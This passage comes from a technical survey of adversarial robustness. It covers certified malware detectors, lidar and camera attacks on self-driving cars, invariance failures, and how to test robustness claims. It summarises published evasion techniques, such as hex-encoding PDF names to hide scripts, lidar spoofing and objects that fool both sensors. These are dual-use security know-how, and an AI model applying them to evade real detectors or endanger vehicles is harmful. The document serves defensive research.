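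f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²,

where f(x) is the detector's malware score and λ sets the penalty for making changes. The defender then retrains on the results. The new constraint is that xᵢ must equal x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

The test used EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that the modified files are still malicious. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

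| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks, no constraint | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| EvadeML attacks | 96% | 98% |

Training against a more restricted simulated attacker produces a stronger detector, probably because an unrestricted attacker deletes the malicious script itself. The detector then trains on a harmless combination of features labeled as malware, which teaches it to give the script less weight.

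Training on EvadeML protected detectors well against EvadeML but little against some other attacks. These detectors mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, which only adds features, while those trained with conserved features scored 100%. Tong and colleagues did not run MalGAN's output as actual PDFs, but they argue that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects.

A detector that used only the eight conserved features of SL2013 withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware and flagged about 4% of harmless files, which is too many for practical use. It also failed when an attacker hid the script under paths that were not among its features.

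The researchers defeated another such detector, based on the file's contents, by writing names like /JavaScript in hexadecimal. The script was still there, but the feature extractor no longer detected it, and robustness fell to 0%. A detector that used all the features, and was trained with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98% of these files. A system that ruled out malware whenever the extractor found no script would therefore have been much less safe than one that treated the script as one piece of evidence.

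### A score that additions cannot lower

Attackers can usually add to a program more easily than they can remove things from it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) bases a robustness guarantee on this difference.

A list x records which features a program has, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The notation x ≤ x′ means that every feature present in x is also present in x′. A detector computes a score s(x) and flags the program if the score is at least a threshold τ. The detector is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies s(x) ≤ s(x′).

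Suppose the detector flags x, and the attacker can only add features. The altered program x′ then satisfies x ≤ x′, so

s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ τ,

and the detector flags x′ too. The proof sets no limit on the number of additions, and it holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector.

Suppose a detector adds 3 points for reading saved passwords, subtracts 1.5 for displaying a calendar, and flags programs with at least 2 points. An attacker can add a calendar to a password stealer, which lowers its score from 3 to 1.5 and lets it escape detection. A monotone detector cannot use negative weights, so adding the calendar could not lower the score.

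The guarantee also requires features that additions cannot lower. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, warn against histograms for this reason. If a byte makes up 30% of a file, doubling the file's length with other bytes reduces that byte's share to 15%, although the number of times it occurs does not fall.

Incer and colleagues adapted their features accordingly:

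- Counts of file operations became yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.
- Loading a library at the start and loading it while running became one feature, because an attacker can easily switch between them.
- The signature feature is 1 if a trusted company has not signed the program. Attackers can remove a signature, which raises the value, but the researchers assumed that they could not obtain one.

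The researchers discarded features that attackers can easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts. Some of the remaining features are hard to change, but not impossible. For example, a malware author may find a way to do without an imported function. The proof therefore covers easy modifications, but not everything a determined programmer could do.

The assumption about signatures has proved too optimistic. Microsoft, which has used monotone models in its Defender antivirus since late 2018, reports that attackers impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates and sign malware with them. Its monotone models do not use certificates.

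Monotone scoring also suits detectors that monitor a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), new lines in the program's log can raise but never lower the estimated probability of malware, so harmless activity cannot cancel earlier evidence.

### The cost in accuracy

Incer and colleagues tested their method on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The ordinary classifier detected an average of 74.6% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier detected 61.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%.

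The researchers call this drop of about 13 points the "cost of security". The monotone classifier had fewer features as well as a constraint on how to use them, so the drop reflects both changes.

Monotonicity prevents an attacker from lowering a program's score by adding features, but it also makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, plus others, it must score at least as high, so a monotone detector cannot flag the malicious program without also flagging the harmless one.

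Most of the lost detections can be recovered by flagging a program when either classifier flags it. The ordinary classifier can then add alarms but not cancel them, which is a one-sided form of the limits on its influence described earlier. The table shows the results for November 2013.

| System | Malware detected | Of which additions cannot evade | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | None guaranteed | 0.91% |
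| Monotone | 61.6% | 61.6% | 1.10% |
| Either one | 72.9% | 55.9% | 1.10% |

The combination's detection rate is 11 percentage points higher than the monotone classifier's at the same false-alarm rate, but its guaranteed detection rate is about 6 points lower. False alarms from the two classifiers add up, so each has to use a stricter threshold than it would alone.

Microsoft also runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones, and says that one monotone model blocks malware that the others miss on about 200,000 devices a month. It combines the models in a stacked ensemble, in which another model weighs their outputs. The guarantee carries over to the final decision only if low scores from the ordinary models cannot outweigh a high monotone score.

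### Monotone detectors in 2025 and 2026

This drawback has shrunk, at least for Android apps. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector that works from text strings such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Earlier detectors usually keep a fixed list of about 10,000 strings and ignore the rest, which is a serious limitation because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

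MalSets uses a language model to turn any string, including a new one, into a list of numbers, which a small network reduces to 200. The detector then keeps the largest value at each position across all strings. Adding strings can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maximums, with no negative weights, so adding strings cannot lower it either.

Ordinary networks add up the contributions of all the strings, so harmless strings can cancel malicious ones. Constraining only the last layer does not prevent this. When Herzog and colleagues constrained the last layer of an older network, the strongest attack still evaded it every time.

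The tests used 224,965 apps from Google Play, and attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The strongest attack hid 64.4% of detected malware from one earlier non-monotone detector and at least 95.7% from each of the others. It never succeeded against a monotone detector, as the proof implies.

The next table gives F1 scores on unattacked apps. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most malware and raises few false alarms.

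| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with a fixed list of strings | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Decision trees with a fixed list of strings | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The constraint still lowers MalSets' score by a fifth, but MalSets does slightly better than the ordinary versions of the older detectors. Reading every string reduces the unavoidable part of this loss. With the fixed list, 32% of malicious apps had no features that would let a monotone detector score them above a particular harmless app, compared with 3% when all strings were used.

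The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model, although they acknowledge that both are feasible.

Gimenez and colleagues address some substitutions with a system called ERDALT. Suppose a Windows program replaces calls to CreateFile with calls to the equivalent CreateFileEx. One count falls and the other rises, so a monotone detector that uses the counts separately loses its guarantee, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks and passes them to a monotone classifier. They describe it as only empirically robust, because an attack missing from the examples may still lower the score.

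They also prove the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses suitably processed features. The published proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, but their definition requires only that the decision stays "malicious". With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the score could fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The converse is still true, because the detector's own yes-or-no decision can serve as the processed feature, but that choice is circular and does not help anyone build a robust detector.

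### A certificate for one class only

Guarantees for monotone detectors cover unlimited additions but no removals. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that covers changes of any kind up to a certified radius. It protects only the class that attackers want to leave, such as malware or spam, because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

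Their classifier first applies a simple function φ to the input, then computes a score g(φ(x)), and flags x if the score is positive. The function g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and never drops below any of its tangent planes. The tangent plane at φ(x) therefore gives a lower limit on the score everywhere else. If a change of length d to the input moves φ(x) by at most Ld, the input stays flagged under every change shorter than

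r = g(φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*).

The last factor measures the slope of the tangent plane. For L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all entries, this factor is the largest slope in any single direction.

Suppose x is a single number, φ(x) = x and g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The score stays positive until x falls to 1, a distance of 2, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than it could be.

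The same calculation fails for the other class. At x = 0.9, the score is −0.19 and the slope is 1.8, so the estimated distance to the boundary is about 0.106. The true distance is 0.1, because the curve rises faster than its tangent.

A designer can enlarge the radii by lowering the threshold for flagging, but the classifier then flags more harmless inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at thresholds where both classes have the same clean accuracy.

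One test represents malware as a grid of 512 × 512 bytes, each scaled to a value between 0 and 1, so an L1 radius of 10 covers arbitrary changes to any 10 bytes. The radii were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, and each took about 0.003 seconds to compute, compared with nearly two minutes for randomised smoothing.

Pfrommer and colleagues say this example is mainly illustrative. Reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without affecting what the program does, which is the original problem with distances. The method fits better where large changes actually disadvantage the attacker.

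### Voting when the corrupted fields are unknown

Sometimes a designer can estimate how many fields an attacker controls but not which ones, as when a few sensors in a network may be compromised. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the fields into blocks, train one model on each block, and have the models vote. Since each field belongs to only one block, altering it can change at most one vote.

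Suppose 25 models vote on a transaction, 17 for "fraud" and 8 for "legitimate". Each altered field can move one vote from "fraud" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap by two.

| Altered fields | Fraud | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |

Altering any four fields therefore cannot change the result, however large the changes are, but altering five may reverse it. In general, the number of fields that can be altered without changing the result is half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, 1 must be subtracted from the gap first, which here gives 8/2, also 4.

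This guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every altered field flips a vote, so it does not require the models' errors to be independent, unlike the accuracy bound for KEMLP's detectors. It also covers tampering with the training data, because an attacker who corrupts one sensor's readings in every training example and in the new input still affects only one model.

The main earlier method takes a vote over up to 100,000 versions of the input, each with a random subset of the fields hidden. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and does not cover changes to the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method is up to 3,000 times faster and has a larger median guarantee, covering 4 fields instead of 1 on weather data and 13 pixels instead of 10 on CIFAR-10.

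When there are more than two labels, votes for those outside the top two don't widen the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off, in which every model chooses between the top two labels. In their example with four models, the run-off raises the number of altered fields the guarantee covers from zero to one.

Dividing the fields into more blocks allows a larger gap in the vote but gives each model fewer fields. With 100 fields and 25 models, each model uses only four. If the fields are informative only in combination, such small models may be inaccurate, and a narrow vote gives a small guarantee.

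A designer should keep related columns in the same block so that changing one fact about a record changes at most one vote. If a loan's amount and instalment are in different blocks, one false statement by the borrower can change two votes. A category such as a customer's home state often becomes 50 yes-or-no columns, and changing the state alters two of them, which can also change two votes if those columns are in different blocks.

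Fields the attacker cannot change can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose 13 of the 17 votes for "fraud" come from models that use only such fields, for example credit-bureau records. Those 13 are a majority of all 25 votes, so no change to the other fields can alter the result.

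## When the robust feature fails

The 13 votes in the last example are safe only if the attacker can't change the credit bureau's records. Every guarantee based on a robust feature depends on a condition like this, and the guarantee can fail in two ways. An attacker may change the feature, causing the system to rule out the correct label. Or the true label may change while the feature stays the same, causing the system to keep an answer that is now wrong.

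### Attacks on the lidar reading

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that stickers left a sign's lidar outline intact, but they also tested attacks that alter the point cloud directly. They trained a network to recognise sign shapes from point clouds, with about 98% accuracy, and searched for small shifts in the points that would make it misidentify the shape.

| Shape output | Successful attacks | Estimated shift in depth |
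|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 98% | 1.2 cm |
| Circle | 91% | 3.1 cm |
| Inverted triangle | 89% | 3.2 cm |
| Diamond | 32% | 1.9 cm |

The researchers excluded these attacks from their threat model because a person might notice shifts of this size on a real sign. But a stop sign whose surface is uneven by a centimetre is still a stop sign, so the altered scan is an adversarial example whether or not anybody notices. It is more reassuring that the attacks were purely digital, since reproducing the displacements on a metal plate, at the resolution of a real lidar, would be much harder.

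They also excluded active attacks, in which the attacker sends signals to the sensor, because they considered them difficult to mount. A lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, and a pulse from another source can be read as one of them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), the work they cite, notes that such an attack requires no contact with the sensor. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks inserted a few hundred false points, while later ones could control 99% of the points within an 83-degree field of view or remove almost all points within 80 degrees.

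These attacks can be mounted on a car moving at road speed, despite earlier claims that moving cars are hard to attack. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports roadside attacks on a car driving at 60 km/h, starting up to 110 metres away, whereas earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. The attacks kept an object hidden from the car's lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the car's braking distance. A second version worked even on recent lidars that mark their pulses to tell them apart from others. In a full test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware crashed into a mock car. The setting favoured the attacker, with a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

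Other results remove further assumptions. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) shows that an attacker can use electromagnetic interference instead of a precisely aimed laser. The interference affected five commercial lidars, and it could hide an object from 5 metres away or add more than 16,000 false points to one model's scan. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) adds and removes objects using only mirrors, so the attacker needs no active equipment. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker is outside the sensor by studying malicious software inside it.

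An attack that hides an obstacle can undermine a shape feature without turning an octagon into a circle, because the missing points leave the system with no shape to work with. If the system then allows every label, only the ordinary classifier is left, and the sticker attack works again. The attacker can force a rejection at will if the system returns no label instead.

An attacker can also falsify a car's estimate of its location. A car can find its position by matching its lidar scan to a map, and *SLAMSpoof* attacks three popular methods of doing this. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks failed because there are many distinctive surfaces. If the car is at an ordinary junction with a stop sign but its false position is on a highway, a rule that highways have no stop signs will exclude the correct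 label.

### Fooling camera and lidar together

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single object can fool a car's camera and lidar at the same time. Designers often assume that an attacker cannot fool all of a car's sensors at once, so that at least one correct reading remains. Stickers change an object's colour but not its shape, and lasers aimed at a lidar had not been shown to fool camera networks. But a solid object's shape affects both the camera's pixels and the lidar's points, so the researchers altered the shapes of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, to make a car's software fail to detect them.

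In tests with three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenes for each, the altered objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. A real lidar failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the object went undetected by both at 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attackers had full knowledge of the software, but the objects also worked about 75% of the time on fusion software they had not been designed for.

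Multiplying the error rates of two sensors overstates how well they protect against an attacker. If each sensor misses 1% of objects and the errors are independent, both miss an object once in 10,000 times. But an object designed to fool both sensors can make them fail together almost every time.

In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that few had tested systems that combine sensors. In their own simulation, coordinated attacks with infrared light and false lidar points produced convincing fake objects. They also report a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree, although *Seeing is Deceiving* cites several systems that flag a lidar object with no counterpart in the camera image. Such a check catches an attack on one sensor but not one that makes both sensors wrong in the same way.

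Tests on commercial sign recognition challenge another assumption, that the attacker starts with a real sign. The pictures in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* resemble logos or graffiti and could appear on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In simulation, they caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while earlier attacks caused none. The correct answer for these pictures is "not a sign", which is missing from a table that lists only road signs. A lidar shape check would still rule out "Stop" for a false stop sign printed on a van, because it has no octagonal outline, but a false US speed limit on a rectangular panel would pass.

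Hiding real signs is harder, because commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Lidar systems that combine successive scans can also retain false readings. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of more than 460,000 lidar scans, adds simulated attacks to recordings of 195 real drives so that researchers can study how these errors build up over time.

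### Repairing the reading or relying on another sensor

Some defenders try to recover the lost measurement. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that a jammed point cloud is almost random noise, with too little structure to recover the scene. It therefore uses the full waveform, the light signal that the sensor records before reducing it to points.

Others compare the lidar with a sensor that the attacker cannot reach in the same way. Nagata and colleagues estimate the car's movement from inertial sensors inside the car, which measure its acceleration and rotation. A laser can shift the position estimated from the lidar, but it cannot make the car accelerate, so the two estimates diverge. The method detected the attacks they tested and reduced the resulting position error. It is less suited to detecting slow, small deviations, because inertial estimates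 drift even without an attack.

Neither defence comes with a proof. A certificate for several sensors is possible, but it needs a stated limit on the attacker. One option is to assume a maximum number of sensors that the attacker controls and let one model per sensor vote, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's models vote on blocks of fields. Suppose models for the camera, lidar and radar all report an obstacle. An attacker who fully controls one sensor, even through malicious software inside it, can only reduce the vote to two against one, but an attacker who controls two can reverse the result.

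When a car has only a camera and a lidar, an attacker who controls one sensor can produce a tie. If the car brakes on a tie, the attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Cao and colleagues' printed object counts as control of both sensors, so the certificate does not cover it. Voting also cannot protect the full label of a sign, because neither lidar nor radar can read the number on a speed-limit sign.

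The certificates of Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker reaches only some of the sensors, so they would suit such a car better than they suited PrimateNet.

The other option is to let the attacker change every sensor's data slightly. Randomised smoothing then applies to the combined input, with noise of standard deviation σ₁ on the camera image and σ₂ on the lidar points. Dividing each input by its own noise level turns this into the standard case, so the label stays the same as long as

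√((d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the L2 lengths of the changes to the image and the points.

Suppose the vote is 99% to 1%, which makes the right-hand side 2.33, and that σ₁ is 0.5 and σ₂ is 2 cm. If the attacker leaves the lidar data unchanged, the certificate covers image changes of up to 1.16. If the attacker also moves nine lidar points by 1 cm each, d₂ is 3 cm, and the certificate covers image changes of only up to 0.89. A single limit applies to the combined change in both sensors, so the certificate covers attacks that alter both together.

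This certificate would cover some of the smallest digital displacements, but not the spoofing attacks, which move points by metres or remove them. Splitting the points into blocks and voting would not help, since removing 96% of the points affects nearly every block. Any guarantee against such attacks has to come from the other sensors.

### A constant feature and a changed label

In the opposite failure, the feature is robust but the correct answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term invariance-based adversarial example for an input x\* that satisfies

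f(x\*) = f(x), but O(x\*) ≠ O(x).

f is the classifier, and O(x) is the true label of x, usually as people judge it. An ordinary adversarial example changes f(x) but leaves O(x) the same.

To find such inputs, the researchers built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A search on a standard network produced the same kind of failure. The researchers attribute this failure to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence in the image.

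Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is one of the simplest robust features, but it can make images of different digits identical. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show a "1" and a "4" that become identical because rounding removes strokes fainter than the threshold, even though a person can see them in the original. Any classifier that uses only the rounded image must give both digits the same label, so it is wrong on at least one of them.

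Certified classifiers can fail in the same way. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits to make people see a different digit. A program moved each image towards a similar one from another class, and one of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the image the same new label.

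| Permitted change | Method | People saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, median 25 of 784 | Automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |

One published classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatic examples of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people on 12%. People had changed their answer on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones, which accounts for almost all of the disagreement. The proof of stability was correct, but the assumption that no change of up to 0.4 could alter the true label was false.

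Undefended classifiers matched human labels more often than robust ones. On the automatically generated examples where people saw a new digit after changes of up to 0.4, an undefended network matched the human label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one robust design and 16% for an adversarially trained network. At 0.3, the limit the adversarially trained network was designed for, the undefended network matched on 33% of examples and the adversarially trained one on none. Training against larger changes increased the disagreement.

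### Why the two failures trade off

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to distance measures that do not match human judgement. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true label, and suppose that some larger changes leave its label alone. Then no stability radius rules out error, because a classifier that is stable only up to ε\* may still misclassify x after one of those larger changes, while one that is stable beyond ε\* must give the same output for x and an image whose true label differs.

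On ImageNet, a change of L2 length 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would remove this conflict. But constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program could use it to label any image by finding the nearest labeled example.

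A flawed dataset can hide a robust feature's failure. In a simplified data model, the first feature is ±½ and its sign determines the true label, while the second is ±1. The second feature matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the world at large, but about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95% on the dataset. However, the permitted changes can alter the true label, and the second feature is almost useless outside the dataset.

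The researchers' experiments show that MNIST contains such features. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST but probably not in handwriting generally. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

This failure does less harm to a system that allows a list of labels than to one that certifies a single label. If somebody changes a stop sign into a genuine yield sign, the colour is still red and both labels are on the list, so the ordinary classifier can still output "Yield". The risk increases as the list gets shorter. If the root classifier uses lidar to detect shape and "Stop" is the only octagonal sign, the system would output "Stop" for every octagon, whatever its surface showed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that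 enforcing an invariance could create new vulnerabilities of this kind.

Larger robust networks have not closed the gap with human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two of four robust ImageNet classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

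The average of about 50% follows from the design, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person. It is more informative that none of the four was clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also helps when a large change leaves the classifier's label the same.

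### Failures without an attacker

A table of features and labels can also become wrong without an attack. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that their invariances hold only for the data and model they come from. Their examples are that in Germany a hexagonal sign can only be a stop sign and a yellow sign can only be a speed limit. Neither rule works as written, because German stop signs are octagonal and the German priority-road sign is a yellow diamond. In the United States, the second rule would exclude yellow turn warnings.

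The failure is more serious in Japan, where the stop sign is a red inverted triangle. Among the German signs in GTSRB, only "Yield" has that shape. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the ordinary classifier for Japan but keeps the German table. A masked system would label every Japanese stop sign "Yield", even if the ordinary classifier predicted "Stop" with full confidence. The car would not stop, even though the lidar reading and the certificate were both correct.

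Fading and poor light can make the extractor misread a sign's colour even when the rule linking colours to labels still holds. The colour extractor that stayed constant on about 75% of stop-sign images failed mostly on dark ones. If the table has no entry for a new type of sign, the correct label is never on the list of allowed labels, so masking always produces a wrong one.

An operator can distinguish these causes by recording, for each sign, the feature's value, the ordinary classifier's top label, the total probability of the allowed labels before renormalising, and the place and time. The table shows the pattern each cause would tend to produce.

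| Cause | Likely pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Rule from another country | From the border onwards, the same feature value and label conflict almost every time, and the classifier is confident |
| Faded sign | Conflicts at one place become more frequent over months, while similar signs nearby cause none |
| Poor light | The reading for the same sign changes with the hour or the weather |
| New type of sign | Similar images appear in many places after a certain date, with low or scattered probabilities |
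| Attack on the sensor | Readings at one place change suddenly, points disappear, or other sensors disagree |
| True label changes, feature does not | There may be no conflict at all |

The overall rate of conflicts can conceal their cause, so it helps to count conflicts separately for each pair of feature value and label. Suppose a car in Japan records 1,000 signs, 20 of which are stop signs, and conflicts normally occur on 1% of signs. The faulty table raises the total from about 10 conflicts to about 30, an increase that bad weather might also cause. The separate counts make the error obvious, because the pair "inverted triangle" and "Stop" rises from almost no conflicts to 20.

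An invariance failure will not show up in any such count if the feature and the classifier agree on the old answer. To find these failures, the operator needs people to label a random sample of signs, including signs on which every part of the system agreed.

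## Testing a claimed guarantee

Labelling a random sample of signs shows how well a deployed system works. To judge the system before deployment, an evaluator can write the guarantee as a conditional statement and check each condition. For masking with a colour feature, the system is guaranteed to output the true label under every permitted change if four conditions hold: the colour reading is correct and constant, the colour table is right, the change does not alter the true label, and the ordinary classifier always scores the true label above the other allowed labels.

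| Premise | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The feature is constant | Prove it for each test image, or attack the extractor directly |
| The feature is correct | Compare the extractor's output with people's readings, including on dark and faded signs |
| The rule is true | Compare the table with the official signs of every country where the system will run |
| The true label is unchanged | Ask people to label images altered as much as the threat model permits |
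| Errors are independent | Count how often the components fail on the same images |

The last premise matters only if the guarantee multiplies probabilities or, like the bound for KEMLP, relies on many detectors not failing together.

An evaluator has to check each premise on the inputs an attacker would choose. The main road-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues and the white-box attacks in KEMLP's evaluation targeted only the ordinary classifier, so they reveal little about whether a feature stays constant when an attacker targets it.

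A proof that a simple feature stays constant under permitted changes can be short. Suppose the feature is the most common colour among a sign's 1,000 pixels, of which 700 are red, 200 yellow and 100 blue. If only 180 of the red pixels are close enough in hue to another colour for a permitted change to move them, at least 520 stay red, so red is always the most common colour. This assumes that the extractor always counts the same 1,000 pixels, so the evaluator must also show that no permitted change affects how the extractor locates the sign.

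*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single counterexample within the certified radius refutes a certificate but not a measured robust accuracy. A robust accuracy of 60%, for example, already allows for failures on 40% of images.

An average can also hide which images are easy to attack. Jung and Szyller took 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, choosing ones close to the boundary between two labels, and replaced each correct label with the second most likely one. After adversarial training, they searched for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value that would restore the original label. They succeeded on 91.1% of the images whose new label the network had learned, while a standard attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the selected images were both borderline and mislabelled.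 Still, the gap is a good reason to report results separately for dark photographs, faded signs and each colour group.

### An error budget

A hypothetical road-sign system reads a sign's colour and rules out labels of other colours. It is tested on 1,000 images, and an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The colour reading stays correct under every permitted change on 900 images. The ordinary classifier resists within-group attacks on 600 images, meaning that no permitted change makes it score another label of the same colour above the true one. The guarantee covers the images in both sets.

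At most 100 of the 600 images can lie outside the 900, so the overlap contains between 500 and 600 images. The guaranteed robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 60%, whether or not the two properties are independent. If they are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. In general, for shares a and b, the overlap is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b.

An image counts as a failure if either component fails on it, so it helps when both fail on the same images, unlike in a vote among detectors. If the 100 images with an unreliable colour reading are dark ones on which the classifier also fails, the overlap is the full 60%. The evaluator can measure the overlap by testing both components on the same images.

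Each additional assumption lowers the guaranteed minimum by at most the rate at which it fails. If the colour table is wrong for 1% of images and a permitted change can alter the true label of another 1%, the minimum falls from 50% to 48%.

This calculation requires proof of both shares. If the 60% comes from an attack experiment, it is only an upper limit. Suppose the evaluator can prove that the colour reading is correct and constant on 90% of images, but can certify resistance to within-group attacks on only 35%. The guaranteed minimum for the full label is then 90 + 35 − 100, or 25%.

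Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend claims specific enough to test, with the accuracy, the limit on changes and the attacker's knowledge all stated. For the invented system, with an attacker who knows all its parts, the evaluator could report:

| Status | Result |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed, up to 8 steps | No label of another colour on at least 90% of images, and the correct label on at least 25% |
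| Tested, up to 8 steps | The strongest attacks on the whole system left 52% of images correct |
| Untested | Stickers, coloured lamps, foreign signs and physical attacks on the sensors |

Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 25% and 52%, provided the colour table is right and no permitted change alters a sign's true label.

### Why rounding and voting hide gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which describes how a slight change to each pixel value would affect the output. The attack moves every value a little in the direction that favours a wrong label, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

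A gradient-based attack can't get past a hard step such as rounding. Both 0.40 and 0.41 round to 0, so a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A colour vote causes a similar problem, because a slight change to one pixel rarely changes the winning colour. The attack makes no progress and the system looks robust, even though raising the pixel from 0.40 to 0.55 would change its rounded value to 1.

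Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The program runs the real system forwards, including the rounding. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it substitutes a smooth function with a similar shape. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a function that, for rounding to 0 or 1, simplifies to

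g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))).

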